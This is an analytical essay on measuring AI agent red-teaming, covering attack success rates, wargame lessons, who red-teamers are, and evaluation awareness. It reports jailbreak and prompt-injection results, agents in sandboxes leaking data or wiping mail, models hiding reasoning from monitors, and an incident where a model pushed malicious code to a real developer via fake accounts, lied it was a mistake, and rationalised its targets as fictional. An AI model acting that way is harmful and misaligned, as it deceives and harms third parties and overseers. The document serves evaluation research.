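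Anthropic's tests of agents that operate a computer through its screen show how much attack success can vary between scenarios. An automated attacker made 200 attempts against Opus 5 in each of 14 scenarios. With extended reasoning switched on, 0.54% of the attempts succeeded, or about 15 out of 2,800. All of these successes came from a single scenario, where the rate was about 7.5%. If the chance of success had been the same in every scenario, we would expect at least one success in about nine of the 14. The average would greatly understate the risk for an owner whose agent does the job in that one scenario, and overstate it for most other owners.

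A person who learns from each refusal can succeed more often than the formula predicts, because *p* rises during the conversation. The rewritten holidays may be an example. So a sandbox team can't predict a persistent attacker's success rate from a single-attempt rate, or the reverse, without data on both.

### Three hundred attempts by twenty people

A team that records every attempt can still overestimate how much it has learned, because attempts by the same person tend to be similar. A red-teamer may keep using the same trick, whether or not it works. If 20 red-teamers each make 15 attempts, those 300 attempts will usually provide less evidence than 300 independent ones.

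Statisticians describe this resemblance with a correlation, written ρ. At zero, two attempts by the same person are no more alike than attempts by two strangers. At one, each person either always succeeds or always fails, so everything after their first attempt is redundant. For *N* attempts in total and *m* per person, the number of independent attempts that would carry the same information is roughly:

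*N* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

If ρ is 0.3, the divisor is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2, so the 300 attempts provide about as much information as 58 independent ones. Suppose 60 of the 300 succeeded, or 20%. Treating all 300 as independent would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 25%, but an effective sample of 58 widens it to roughly 10% to 30%.

More attempts by the same people barely help. If each of the twenty made 30 attempts, the equivalent number would rise only from 58 to 62. The same total of 600 attempts, spread across forty people making 15 each, would raise it to 115. The value of 0.3 is an assumption, and none of the four main sandbox exercises reports a figure that could replace it. The formula also leaves out the links that an agent's memory creates between attempts by different people, so the real number could be lower.

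### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines when two attack success rates can be meaningfully compared. It draws an analogy to medical trials, where a survival rate matters mainly as an estimate of survival among future patients. Similarly, an attack success rate estimates how often attacks of a defined kind, made under defined conditions, would succeed by a defined criterion. Many studies never define these things, so it is unclear what their rates estimate.

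Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, is that the quantities behind the rates must be worth comparing. Comparing two-year survival on one medical treatment with three-year survival on another would fail this condition. The second, measurement validity, is that each rate must accurately measure its quantity.

Their main example of incoherence comes from work on jailbreaks, techniques for making a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. One published study reported that its new method succeeded for 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an established method. But the new method generated 392 responses to each request and selected the most promising one, while the old method generated only one. By the formula above, a request that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once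 in 392 independent tries. The new method may still be better, but we can't tell from those two percentages.

They then tested repetition alone by sending harmful requests from a second study to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, without any jailbreak, on a setting that made its responses highly varied. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the second study had reached 88% on that model. The two figures came from different judging systems, so they aren't strictly comparable either, but they make it doubtful that the cleverness of the attacks explains most of their success.

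Measurement can go wrong even when the quantities match. Researchers usually let another model judge whether an attack succeeded, and judges make mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the rate a study will report on average is:

(share of real successes the judge recognises) × α + (share of failures it mistakes for successes) × (1 − α)

A judge can be equally accurate on two equally vulnerable systems and still make one look safer. Suppose half of all attacks succeed against each system. If the judge recognises 90% of the successes on the first system and wrongly counts 30% of the failures as successes, it will report a 60% success rate. If it recognises 76% of the successes on the second and wrongly counts 16% of the failures, it will report 46%. The judge is right 80% of the time on both. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a real case in which judges often misread one Claude model's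 distinctive way of refusing as compliance.

The test requests can be faulty too. One set of supposedly harmful requests included a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. A model that answers it hasn't obviously done anything wrong, so a high attack success rate on such requests doesn't measure danger.

Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red-teaming that aims only to produce examples of bad behaviour, and *Agents of Chaos* describes its red-teaming this way. Their criticism would apply if a reader compared the number of failures by its Kimi agents with the number by its Claude agents. One researcher spent a long conversation extracting concessions from Ash, while other agents received a few emails, so the comparison would treat the best of many attempts as equivalent to a single attempt.

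The choice of test can even change which model ranks first. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) tested leading commercial models with single messages and with longer conversations, and the models ranked differently in the two tests. A sandbox is mostly long conversations, so a ranking from single messages may not hold there.

One model can also have several correct attack success rates. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's success rates for attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol as about 0.05% when the attack was sent directly in the chat and 3.77% when it was hidden in content that an agent processes. Anthropic's figures for the same model, on a different set of hidden attacks, were 3.1% for one attempt and 20.0% within 15 attempts. The highest rate is about 400 times the lowest, mostly because of where the attack was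 placed and how many attempts the attacker had.

### Competitions that keep count

Two large contests run by the security company Gray Swan recorded the attempts that an open sandbox tends to leave unrecorded. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* describes the first, in which almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models over about a month in spring 2025. They made about 1.8 million attempts across 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded.

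The same paper gives an overall success rate of 12.7%, with 5.7% for direct attacks and 27.1% for attacks hidden in outside material. It does not explain why the overall rate is almost four times the figure per attempt. One possible reason is that the paper defines the success rate per user session, and a session might include several attempts. Another is that the 12.7% may give equal weight to scenarios that attracted very different numbers of attempts. To interpret a success rate, readers therefore need to know what the researchers counted as one attempt and how they averaged the results, even when every attempt is recorded.

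The organisers also turned the best attacks into a fixed benchmark. Most models broke their rules in nearly every scenario within ten to a hundred attempts. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had retired this benchmark for its own models, which had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. The original result was sound, but it covered particular attacks on the models of early 2025. The existence claims in *Agents of Chaos* can become outdated in the same way, since they concern two models and a scaffold from February 2026.

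The later contest, reported in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, is better suited to comparing models. The organisers hid the models' names and shuffled them for each participant, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. Attack success rates per chat ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' ranking stayed largely the same throughout the contest, so the gap probably reflects a real difference in how they handled these attacks.

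The size of the gap still depends on the definition of success. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent take a harmful action and also conceal it in its final reply to the user. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of chats, and about half of those also met the other criteria. The published figures imply that Opus 4.5 took it in about 2% of chats, and that about a quarter of those met the other criteria. Gemini was therefore 17 times as vulnerable as Opus 4.5 under the full definition, but roughly eight times as vulnerable if the harmful action alone counts as success.

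The stated precision is also doubtful. For agents that used simulated tools, the paper gives a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow requires roughly 90,000 independent attempts, but at most 464 people made the attempts, and the paper acknowledges that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence. If attempts by the same person had a correlation of only 0.05, 464 people could provide no more information than about 9,300 independent attempts, however many they made. The interval would then be about three times as wide. This would hardly affect the comparison between 0.5% and 8.5%, but it could easily change which of two models with similar rates ranks higher.

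After the contest, the organisers reran a selection of the successful attacks. Some failed even against the model they had first worked on, although for the Claude and GPT models at least half worked again. Likewise, an attack that succeeds once in a sandbox may work on that agent almost every time or only rarely. The success is a valid counterexample in both cases, but an engineer who changes the scaffold and sees the attack fail once can't conclude that the change fixed anything.

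The contest's attackers could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to cause, advantages that a stranger would lack. The paper therefore treats its rates as an upper bound on vulnerability, but only to single-turn attacks. Unlike the people who pressed Ash and Jarvis, the contest's attackers could not reply to the agent's answer within the same conversation, so the bound does not cover most of the failures in *Agents of Chaos*.

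## How much do the results depend on who the red-teamers are?

In the later Gray Swan contest, a few skilled participants disproportionately influenced the success rates. This is a player effect, a difference in results caused by who takes part and what motivates them. Wargames depend entirely on human players, so wargamers have had to learn how these effects arise.

Every wargame assumes that players will make the best decisions they can. Those decisions can be wrong, since somebody has to lose, but Rubel warns that careless or capricious ones contaminate the results. Even conscientious players tend to be more aggressive than they would be in a war, because no lives are at stake and no subordinate is protesting that an order puts people in needless danger. Blue players in Cold War games often lost groups of amphibious ships by leaving them in exposed positions. Players also know that the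 game will end, so they don't have to plan for what comes after the last move.

A red-teamer in a sandbox risks little by pushing a story too far. A fraudster who does so may lose a victim after weeks of preparation and leave evidence for the police, while a volunteer loses an afternoon. Agents with memory give a failed attempt some consequences, because they can stay suspicious of someone who has already tried to trick them. But a volunteer can open a new channel, as Ash's impersonator did, or let a colleague try.

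Rubel also describes players who "fight the scenario", objecting to the story or the forces they were given as a hedge against losing. In a sandbox, the people responsible for the agent have the strongest reason to do this. For example, the owner of a wiped mailbox could object that the agent had no tool for deleting a single message. That objection is true, so researchers should test such objections whatever the motive.

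The control group sometimes forbids a reasonable move by the Red side because the game has to reach a particular situation, and Red players may then become cynical and stop trying. Results are also suspect if key players don't understand the concept under test. For example, a sandbox that tests whether owners can supervise their agents needs owners who know how to inspect an agent's memory and withdraw its permissions.

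### Bosses, senior players and sponsors

People who never make a move can also affect the result. Downes-Martin (2014), in *The Three Witches of War Gaming*, says a game's director has to manage three groups: the director's superiors, the senior players who lead each team, and the sponsor who commissioned the game. All three often try to change the design, sometimes during play. Downes-Martin objects that they are rarely experts in game design and have a conflict of interest because they care about the answer.

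He once watched a senior leader and a member of the sponsor's staff force changes in the middle of a major game, over the director's objections. Analysts could no longer relate information from before the changes to information from after them. In another game, a retired three-star officer leading a team redesigned the game during play, which seriously damaged the results for its four-star sponsor.

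Interference can also begin before anyone plays. One sponsor's staff told Downes-Martin what the sponsor most wanted to learn and saw no need for him to meet the sponsor. He insisted on a meeting, and the sponsor flatly contradicted the staff. He therefore advises directors to ask sponsors in person what they want, why they want it and why they don't already have it. If superiors still order a change during play, the director should explain the likely damage and record in the final report who made the change and what effect it had.

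Downes-Martin borrows a list of three risk factors found in nearly all cases of scientific fraud. The perpetrators thought they already knew the answer, were under career pressure, and worked in a field where nobody expects to reproduce an individual experiment precisely. These factors are easy to find in sandbox research, though they don't show that anyone has cheated. A laboratory that expects agents to fail may publish a better paper if they do, while a company testing its own product has the opposite incentive.

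The wargamers' working group that Downes-Martin later chaired recommends letting sponsors play Red, but never letting them play Blue or judge the outcome. By this rule, researchers can reasonably attack an agent they expect to fail. In *Agents of Chaos*, however, several attackers, including Natalie Shapira, also co-wrote the paper, so they helped decide what their own attacks had shown. The team links its cases to the raw logs, so outsiders can check those judgements. But outsiders can't tell from the logs which other attacks the same people might have tried if they had expected the agents to hold out.

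### The fleet that came back

The best-known dispute about a red team concerns Millennium Challenge 2002, a three-week US military exercise that cost $250 million and involved 13,500 personnel. Zenko (2015), in *Millennium Challenge*, reconstructs it from the final report and interviews with most of the senior officials. The exercise combined computer simulation with live troops to assess new ideas about fast, networked warfare in a scenario set in 2007. A Blue team of 350 represented the US military, and a Red team of 90 represented an unnamed enemy, widely understood to be Iraq or Iran.

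General Buck Kernan, whose Joint Forces Command ran the exercise, chose a retired Marine general named Paul Van Riper to command Red. Kernan considered him a "devious sort of guy" and therefore ideal. Van Riper already distrusted the ideas being tested. In the previous year's exercise, the control group had told him that Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, even though the Blue commander never knew where they were. The command promised him that the next exercise would be honest and allow free play.

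Blue opened with an ultimatum whose demands included surrender. Van Riper concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. His forces fired missiles from the ground, from commercial ships and from low-flying aircraft that kept radio silence, while speedboats packed with explosives rammed the fleet. They sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, which Van Riper estimated took five or ten minutes.

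Kernan then told the control group to refloat the fleet. Blue learned from the first attack and fended off the later ones. When Blue prepared to land troops, the control group forbade Red to fire on the transport aircraft and ordered it to place its air defences where Blue could easily destroy them. Van Riper stepped down as commander after six days and stayed on as an adviser. Blue achieved most of its objectives.

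#### What Red objected to

Van Riper set out his complaints in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), which the US government declassified in 2024. He estimated how much each restriction would affect the assessment. For example, he expected news coverage biased towards Blue to have a minor influence and restrictions on his use of missiles to have a significant one.

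Many of the restrictions came from how the organisers had built and staffed the exercise. For twelve hours each night, Red could not begin a significant attack, reportedly because Blue's side had too few support staff to work around the clock. A real enemy could have exploited that shortage. Red also wanted terrorists to shoot down a civilian aircraft in Blue's service, but the control group refused because the computer handling Blue's deployment was short of memory.

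The most serious dispute was over the ships. A retired naval officer with 30 years' experience in surface warfare reviewed the simulation's results and judged that Red had destroyed several major warships. The control group ruled that Red had destroyed only four ships, none of them a major warship or an amphibious ship. Van Riper reports that the group had worked backwards from the smallest fleet Blue needed to continue. He also reports that the simulation had favored his own side by wrongly preventing some of Blue's missiles from intercepting air-launched weapons. Once the naval officer allowed for this, Blue lost one cruiser fewer.

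From 29 July, the exercise director gave operational instructions directly to Van Riper's chief of staff. Van Riper concluded that from then on Blue no longer faced an enemy who could think and adapt. He also warned against drawing any conclusions from Blue's success in missile defence, partly because Blue had fired 67 more advanced interceptors than it could have had in 2007, even if the first batch had arrived a year early.

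#### What the control group answered

Kernan gave the command's side at a September press briefing, published as *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002). He said that Red had been free to think but "not unconstrained", because every exercise has limited time, equipment and troops. The command could quickly reset simulated forces but not live ones, and the services needed some of the equipment for real operations. Zenko adds that the live landing had to take place within 36 hours. If the fleet had stayed sunk, thousands of people might have had little left to do, and the command could not have tested the landing, which was part of the exercise because Congress required live forces.

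Kernan also told Van Riper that he was playing out of character, because the real enemy would never have done what Van Riper did. *IX. How MC 02 played out from USJFCOM's perspective* (2006), a blog post that collects the command's arguments, includes another of Kernan's replies, that in a real operation the whole fleet would probably not have been so close to the shore.

That last argument is fair, but it doesn't only help Blue. Van Riper complained that the control group had let Blue's ships reach the Gulf before play began, without allowing Red to lay mines or attack them on the way. Blue could therefore blame that decision for placing its fleet within easy reach of Red's attack, and Red could blame it for letting the fleet arrive safely. Both the fleet's safe arrival and the attack's success depended on the control group's decision.

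The argument about character is weaker. Kernan chose Van Riper for his deviousness and said before the exercise that Red could win. He later regretted using the words "free play". In its final report, U.S. Joint Forces Command called the exercise the most extensive and realistic assessment of its concepts to date, but Zenko quotes a passage from the same report in which the command admits that the control group eventually constrained Red until "the end state was scripted".

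Van Riper was not neutral either. Zenko writes that he set out to win outright and expose the weaknesses of ideas he considered dangerous. A real enemy would also want to win, so his motive does not make the attack less informative, but it does mean that the exercise can't show how likely a typical commander would be to attack this way. Nate Jones, the journalist who requested the report, judged that its findings foreshadowed the difficulties of the 2003 invasion of Iraq (National Security Archive, 2024). This is some support for Red's approach, though such parallels are easier to notice afterwards.

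Refloating the ships was a defensible way to use the remaining two and a half weeks. But Blue's eventual victory should not have counted in favour of the new ideas, because by then the control group had largely decided who would win. A sandbox team faces a similar choice when an attacker destroys an agent's memory on the third day. It can restore the agent so that other volunteers can test it, but the restored agent's later successes don't cancel the earlier failure.

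### Would other players have decided differently?

A different Red commander might have waited for Blue to attack, and the fleet might have survived. Sandbox researchers often have to choose between recruiting experienced attackers and asking students or colleagues, and this choice matters more for some claims than for others.

A leak caused by a student is as real as one caused by an expert, and may be more worrying because it took less skill. But if no student manages to cause a leak, an expert still might.

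Attack success rates depend on the mix of red-teamers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that experts succeed in 40% of their conversations with an agent and students in 10%. A team of mostly experts will measure a rate close to 40%, and a team of mostly students will measure one close to 10%. Each rate can be accurate for the people who took part, but it applies to the agent's future visitors only if they resemble that team.

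Comparisons between two agents or two scaffolds depend less on who the red-teamers are, but they can still mislead. If a new scaffold halves both success rates, to 20% for experts and 5% for students, a test with either group will show the same relative improvement. But if the scaffold only blocks well-known tricks, students who copied those tricks from the internet might drop from 10% to 1%, while experts who invent their own drop only from 40% to 38%. A test with students would then greatly overstate the improvement against experts. If students had never succeeded against the old scaffold, their results could not show an improvement.

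The same question arises when military experiments use civilians to represent officers. Lin-Greenberg avoided it by recruiting only people with military backgrounds for both the drone wargames and the survey, so the agreement between the two is not evidence that civilians would respond the same way. To test that, researchers would have to give officers and civilians the same scenario and compare the drone's effect in each group, because civilians could be more warlike overall and still react to the drone as officers do.

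Red-teamers' expertise also has to match the kind of attack being tested. Downes-Martin and colleagues ask for players who reliably represent the tastes and beliefs of the people whose roles they play. An AI researcher is an expert on language models but may know much less than an experienced con artist about winning a stranger's trust. A team of researchers is therefore highly skilled at one kind of attack but perhaps amateur at another.

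### Colleagues as attackers

The attackers in *Agents of Chaos* were volunteers from the lab that ran the exercise and from among its collaborators. Shapira and colleagues intended the exercise to match the situations that publicly deployed agents will inevitably face, but it matches some of them much better than others.

The agents had more reason to trust these people than they would have had to trust strangers. The exercise began with the agents sending greetings to members of the lab, so they had already contacted some of the later attackers. Mira said it had moved a file for Shapira because it trusted the context of her research, so her real profession had worked as a cover story. A stranger would have to invent such a background, although this may not be much of an obstacle, since Jarvis accepted an invented project from a person it had never dealt with.

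The attackers also knew things that most outsiders would not. The researcher who pressed Jarvis to alter a bank account number knew that the agent shared storage with the mail server, and based an argument on that. Jarvis still refused, which is more impressive given the researcher's inside knowledge. Attackers in Millennium Challenge had stricter limits on what they could know. Filters removed Blue's true positions from the workstations that Van Riper used to follow his units, and he hid details of his plans from the man playing his own side's political leader.

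Owners sometimes helped the attackers as well. While Shapira was testing whether ordinary correspondence could fill the agents' storage, their owner, Andy, watched the server and confirmed that each exchange used more space. His feedback helped the researchers measure the damage, but it probably also made the attack easier to direct, and real attackers seldom get such feedback from their victims.

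The red-teamers' friendship also limited the attacks. Shapira stopped sending large attachments once the mail server had failed, although she might have found a way to continue. A hostile visitor would have had less reason to stop. When Ash wiped its email, Chris complained that Shapira had broken his toy, but an owner who depended on that mailbox for work might have lost much more.

A successful attack also didn't have to make money. Two agents talking in circles for an hour may interest a researcher, but they earn a thief nothing. Thieves would probably prefer a dull trick that works on thousands of agents to an ingenious one that works only on Ash. The exercise is therefore likely to over-represent unusual attacks and under-represent repetitive ones. The request that got an agent to disclose bank details is an exception, because a thief would want those details and could reuse the request.

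The researcher who pressured Ash into promising to leave the server was only partly playing a role, because he was objecting to a real breach of his privacy. He may have exaggerated his anger, but an agent in public use could easily meet somebody with the same grievance. A second researcher then exposed an inconsistency between what Ash had said in a private conversation and what it was saying in public, which gave the first more to complain about. Any two people who know each other could do the same.

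The table compares the volunteers with people an agent might meet in deployment. The last column gives a judgement of the likely direction of the error, which nobody has measured.

| Person in deployment | What the volunteers shared with them | What was different | Likely effect on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious tinkerer | Technical skill, free time, enjoyment of breaking things | Closer to the owners and better informed | Fairly well represented |
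| Fraudster | False stories, urgency, interest in private data | No need for profit, no legal risk, less practice in deception | Too many elaborate attacks, too few repetitive ones |
| Hostile colleague or former employee | Knowledge of names and systems, an existing relationship | No real wish to cause harm | Access is realistic, damage probably understated |
| Well-funded criminal or state group | Technical training | Two weeks, no comparable budget or specialised team | Danger probably understated |
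| Ordinary user | Conversation in plain language | Does not want the agent to fail | Failures too frequent, harm from misplaced trust under-represented |

Ordinary users are the largest group and the hardest for a red team to represent. They ask vague questions, believe confident answers and share real secrets because they need help. The trial at Edge Esmeralda covered this group far better. Residents there found that agents had invented facts about them, which a red-teamer looking for stolen passwords might have missed. The two exercises also used different agents and tools, so averaging their results would not show what happens with a realistic population of users.

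### A profession of computer scientists

*Agents of Chaos* relied on people with a technical background, as other red-teaming work has. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of attacks on language models. All 22 had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. The interviewees came from eight countries, but none had worked on red-teaming with experts from outside computer science.

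For their interviews, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues looked for people who had worked on public collections of attacks in natural language, and excluded work focused on security exploits or writing code. Of the 76 people they invited, 16 worked in industry, and only three of those 16 agreed to take part. The interviews therefore mainly cover academics who specialize in misleading language models through text, and we may learn little from them about professional penetration testers or the private red teams at AI companies.

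Within that group, training shaped what people looked for. Twenty of the 22 treated red-teaming as a search through an enormous space of possible prompts and aimed to cover as much of it as possible. The other two treated it as detecting offensive or contradictory text. Nineteen of the 22 worked on single-message attacks. Many of the failures in live sandboxes came from long conversations, so even a very experienced team recruited from this field could have little practice in the attacks that matter most there.

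Red-teamers also use personal judgement to decide what counts as harm. One interviewee prioritised requests for illegal advice because fake news about celebrities seemed less severe. Another was unsure whether questions about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the one where he did his research. A third said that a professional has to judge instructions for making poison gas, because a computer scientist can't tell whether they would work.

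The language red-teamers write in also affects the results. One interviewee asked a model in English and Chinese whether long phone use would damage his eyesight. The English answer was harsh and sarcastic, while the Chinese one told him not to worry. Another interviewee found that a model could resist an attack in one language but fail when the same sentence mixed several languages. Red-teamers who all write in English would miss both problems, however many of them were in the sandbox.

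These shared habits make agreement among red-teamers weaker evidence. If ten red-teamers with similar training all fail to find a certain weakness, they may all have searched in the same places. Rubel made a related criticism of wargames in which the same senior experts kept repeating their favourite opinions. A fraud investigator or an experienced receptionist might be more likely to find something new than an eleventh computer scientist.

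### Software in place of people

People are expensive and change from one trial to the next, so researchers increasingly use software to carry out attacks or judge the results. Programs such as Anthropic's automated attacker aren't affected by boredom or a desire for credit, as people can be. One person interviewed by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues had helped run a competition that produced more than two million interactions, too many for anyone to read. Another described red-teaming as using one language model to provoke a second into contradicting itself.

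Researchers can also reset an automated attacker, which they can't do with a person. This lets them restore both the attacker and the agent to the same point in a conversation and rerun it from there. Unlike a fixed script, the attacker can still base its replies on what the agent says.

A large number of attempts can hide how few ideas they contain. One interviewee found that most of the more than 100 harmful actions in a well-known collection were rewordings of the same few. Others warned that software can cover many prompts that differ by only a few words. One researcher used software to reach more topics and people to supply subtler attacks. These are practitioners' impressions, and the interviews did not measure whether people or software find more failures.

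The attack on Ash's identity suggests how people and software could divide the work. To find the route through a new private channel, somebody had to notice that Ash might not stay suspicious of the same person in a different channel. A program that could only send messages in the original channel would never have found that route, however persuasive its messages became. Once the route was known, though, a program could have repeated the attack hundreds of times with different wording to estimate how often it worked.

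Software can also play the owners and ordinary users, but these roles are harder to fill than the attacker's because the results depend more on realistic behavior. If a simulated attacker persuades an agent to delete its memory, the agent has still deleted it, which refutes a claim that the agent is safe. If simulated customers rarely cause problems, that low rate depends on how closely they behave like real customers. A language model playing a customer may write more clearly than a tired person, or politely repeat information that a person would expect the agent to remember.

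Researchers can check whether simulated users produce the same results as people by having both talk to copies of the same agent, starting from the same saved state with the same task. Matching failure rates would be encouraging but not enough, because the causes could differ. Real users might fail because they trusted a false answer, and simulated users because they gave contradictory instructions. Fixing one problem might not help with the other. The researchers would also need to compare the kinds of failure, and repeat the comparison whenever the agent's model or the simulated users' model changed.

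Simulating an owner would also require deciding when the owner pays attention. Ash had spent more than an hour promising to leave the server when Chris told it to stay. A simulated Chris who checked every five minutes would have ended the episode almost at once, but if he checked once a day, it might still have been going on when he next looked.

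## Do agents behave differently when they suspect a test?

Agents in a live sandbox may suspect that they are being tested. In the fifteenth case in *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira and colleagues, the agents Doug and Mira rejected a man who claimed to be their locked-out owner, and they also raised the possibility that someone was testing them. They were right, which makes their refusal harder to interpret. If they refused because the man's story was weak, they would probably refuse a real impostor too, but if they refused because the situation looked like a test, an impostor whose approach looked more ordinary might succeed.

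The word "test" is ambiguous here too. An agent may suspect that its owner is running a security drill, as companies do when they send fake phishing emails to their own staff, without suspecting that its whole environment is an experiment.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Researchers often compare it to the Hawthorne effect, the tendency of people to change their behaviour when they know they are being observed. In military tests, this problem affects the crew but not the equipment, because a radar does not detect more aircraft when engineers are watching it. An agent in a sandbox is the equipment under test, but it can react to the test as a crew would.

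### Saying it, considering it and acting on it

An agent can say that it may be in a test, either in a message or in the reasoning it writes before it acts (its chain of thought). It can also consider the possibility without writing about it, and it can act differently because of it. None of these implies the others. An agent might mention a test and then do what it would have done anyway, or become more careful without explaining why.

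Most published figures concern the first two. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests models before release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The figure doesn't measure how often the suspicion changed what the model did.

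Written reasoning is also becoming a less complete record of what a model has considered. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the same research, says that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The previous best among the tested models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a specified topic out of their reasoning when researchers tell them to, although they struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. Still, when an agent never mentions a test in its log, that is weaker evidence than it was a year ago that the agent didn't suspect one.

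In its account of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic tried to examine more directly whether awareness of a test affects behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal evidence connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

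These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post that criticises Anthropic for reporting how common the awareness is without estimating its effect. The criticism seems right. A judge can connect a model's suspicion to its choice without knowing what the model would have chosen otherwise, and the 43% figure doesn't show whether the choices became safer or riskier. The figure also doesn't conflict with AISI's 96%, since a model can consider the possibility of a test far more often than it acts on it, and the two teams used different tests.

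### A real person taken for part of the exercise

In July 2026 a model made the opposite mistake and treated real people as part of a test. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a comparison of two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents practise attacks. Seven models tried to retrieve a protected piece of data over 122 runs. AISI had given them internet access to download tools and had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity.

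On 28 July AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through the Tor anonymity network. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. They found that agents had taken 19 distinct actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reconstructs the most serious run. Mythos 5 first tried permitted methods, which failed. It then concluded that the target network obtained software from GitHub, a public site where programmers share code, and searched the site for a project that might be connected. It chose one belonging to a developer with no link to the exercise.

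Mythos 5 submitted a change containing malicious code to the project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. The model called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to correct it, and tried to add the malicious code again. It continued until it reached its text limit. The maintainer never accepted the change, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

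AISI accepts part of the responsibility. In some runs, the instructions wrongly prohibited the intended route to the data, so the task looked impossible without breaking the rules. XenoSpectrum reports that Mythos 5 attacked the forbidden route in seven of its ten runs with these faulty instructions. But the model also took unsanctioned actions in some runs with correct instructions. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used.

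During the attack, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas", as if the organisers had invented them. AISI could not say at first how far the model had treated the situation as fictional. This matters for any sandbox because attacking a person the agent has good reason to consider fictional is a different error from attacking someone it recognises as real.

Anthropic's models had already attacked real systems during supposed simulations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. People had given the model a false belief in those cases, whereas Mythos 5 largely inferred its conclusion about the maintainer on its own in AISI's test.

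### Replaying the attack

AISI investigated that inference by rerunning the task from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). When the text of a long task outgrows the context window, the model writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers produced such a summary for the point just before the submission and replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones.

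They then added up to 16 clarifications, including that the accounts belonged to real people outside the authorised targets, that the internet connection was live, and that the attack would have real consequences. Copies of the model continued from the edited summaries for up to 50 turns. A program without internet access simulated the responses to their commands, so nothing they did reached the outside world. The researchers also questioned the model directly from the same starting points.

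After about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16 clarifications in place, all 25 copies still continued the attack. This is consistent with a true rate of continuing anywhere above about 89%, so the clarifications can't have had much effect on its behaviour.

The researchers then added a section that told the model in capital letters not to attack, repeated that the accounts were real, and told it to undo what it had done. Three of 25 copies still attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues reasonably emphasise those three, but the other 22 also matter for explaining the behaviour. The new section stopped most of the attacks, whereas accurate information about the victims had stopped none. Because the section did more than prohibit attacks, we can't credit the prohibition alone.

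If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed the maintainer was simulated, correcting that mistake should have reduced the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that the model engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it finish the task. They compiled 15 bad arguments that models gave for treating the maintainer as simulated. The most common, in 90% of responses, was that the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. Another, in 34%, was that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution. The researchers found no comparably bad arguments that the maintainer was real.

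Mythos 5 also became more likely to call the maintainer simulated as an attack went on. New evidence does not seem to explain this. Another model reviewed what Mythos 5 had observed in 25 of these runs. It judged that the observations counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only one.

The order of events in a sandbox log is therefore weak evidence of what caused them. An agent that writes "this is probably staged" and then does something harmful may have acted because of that belief, or it may have already been heading toward the harmful action and come up with the belief as an excuse.

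### What the replays can isolate

Because the replays hold the agent's history fixed and change only the information in its summary, they are much better evidence of that information's effect than the original incident, in which nobody varied anything. They can't show what the original agent believed, and they cover a narrow situation.

Every replay began in the middle of an attack. The summary recorded that the agent had already created an account and posted a malicious message, and its list of next steps still included the attack. According to XenoSpectrum's account of the two organisations' analyses, attacks were less common when the model recognised the harm early, but they almost never stopped once they had begun. The result therefore applies to an agent that is already carrying out a plan. Telling the agent clearly on the first day that everyone on GitHub was real might have worked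 better.

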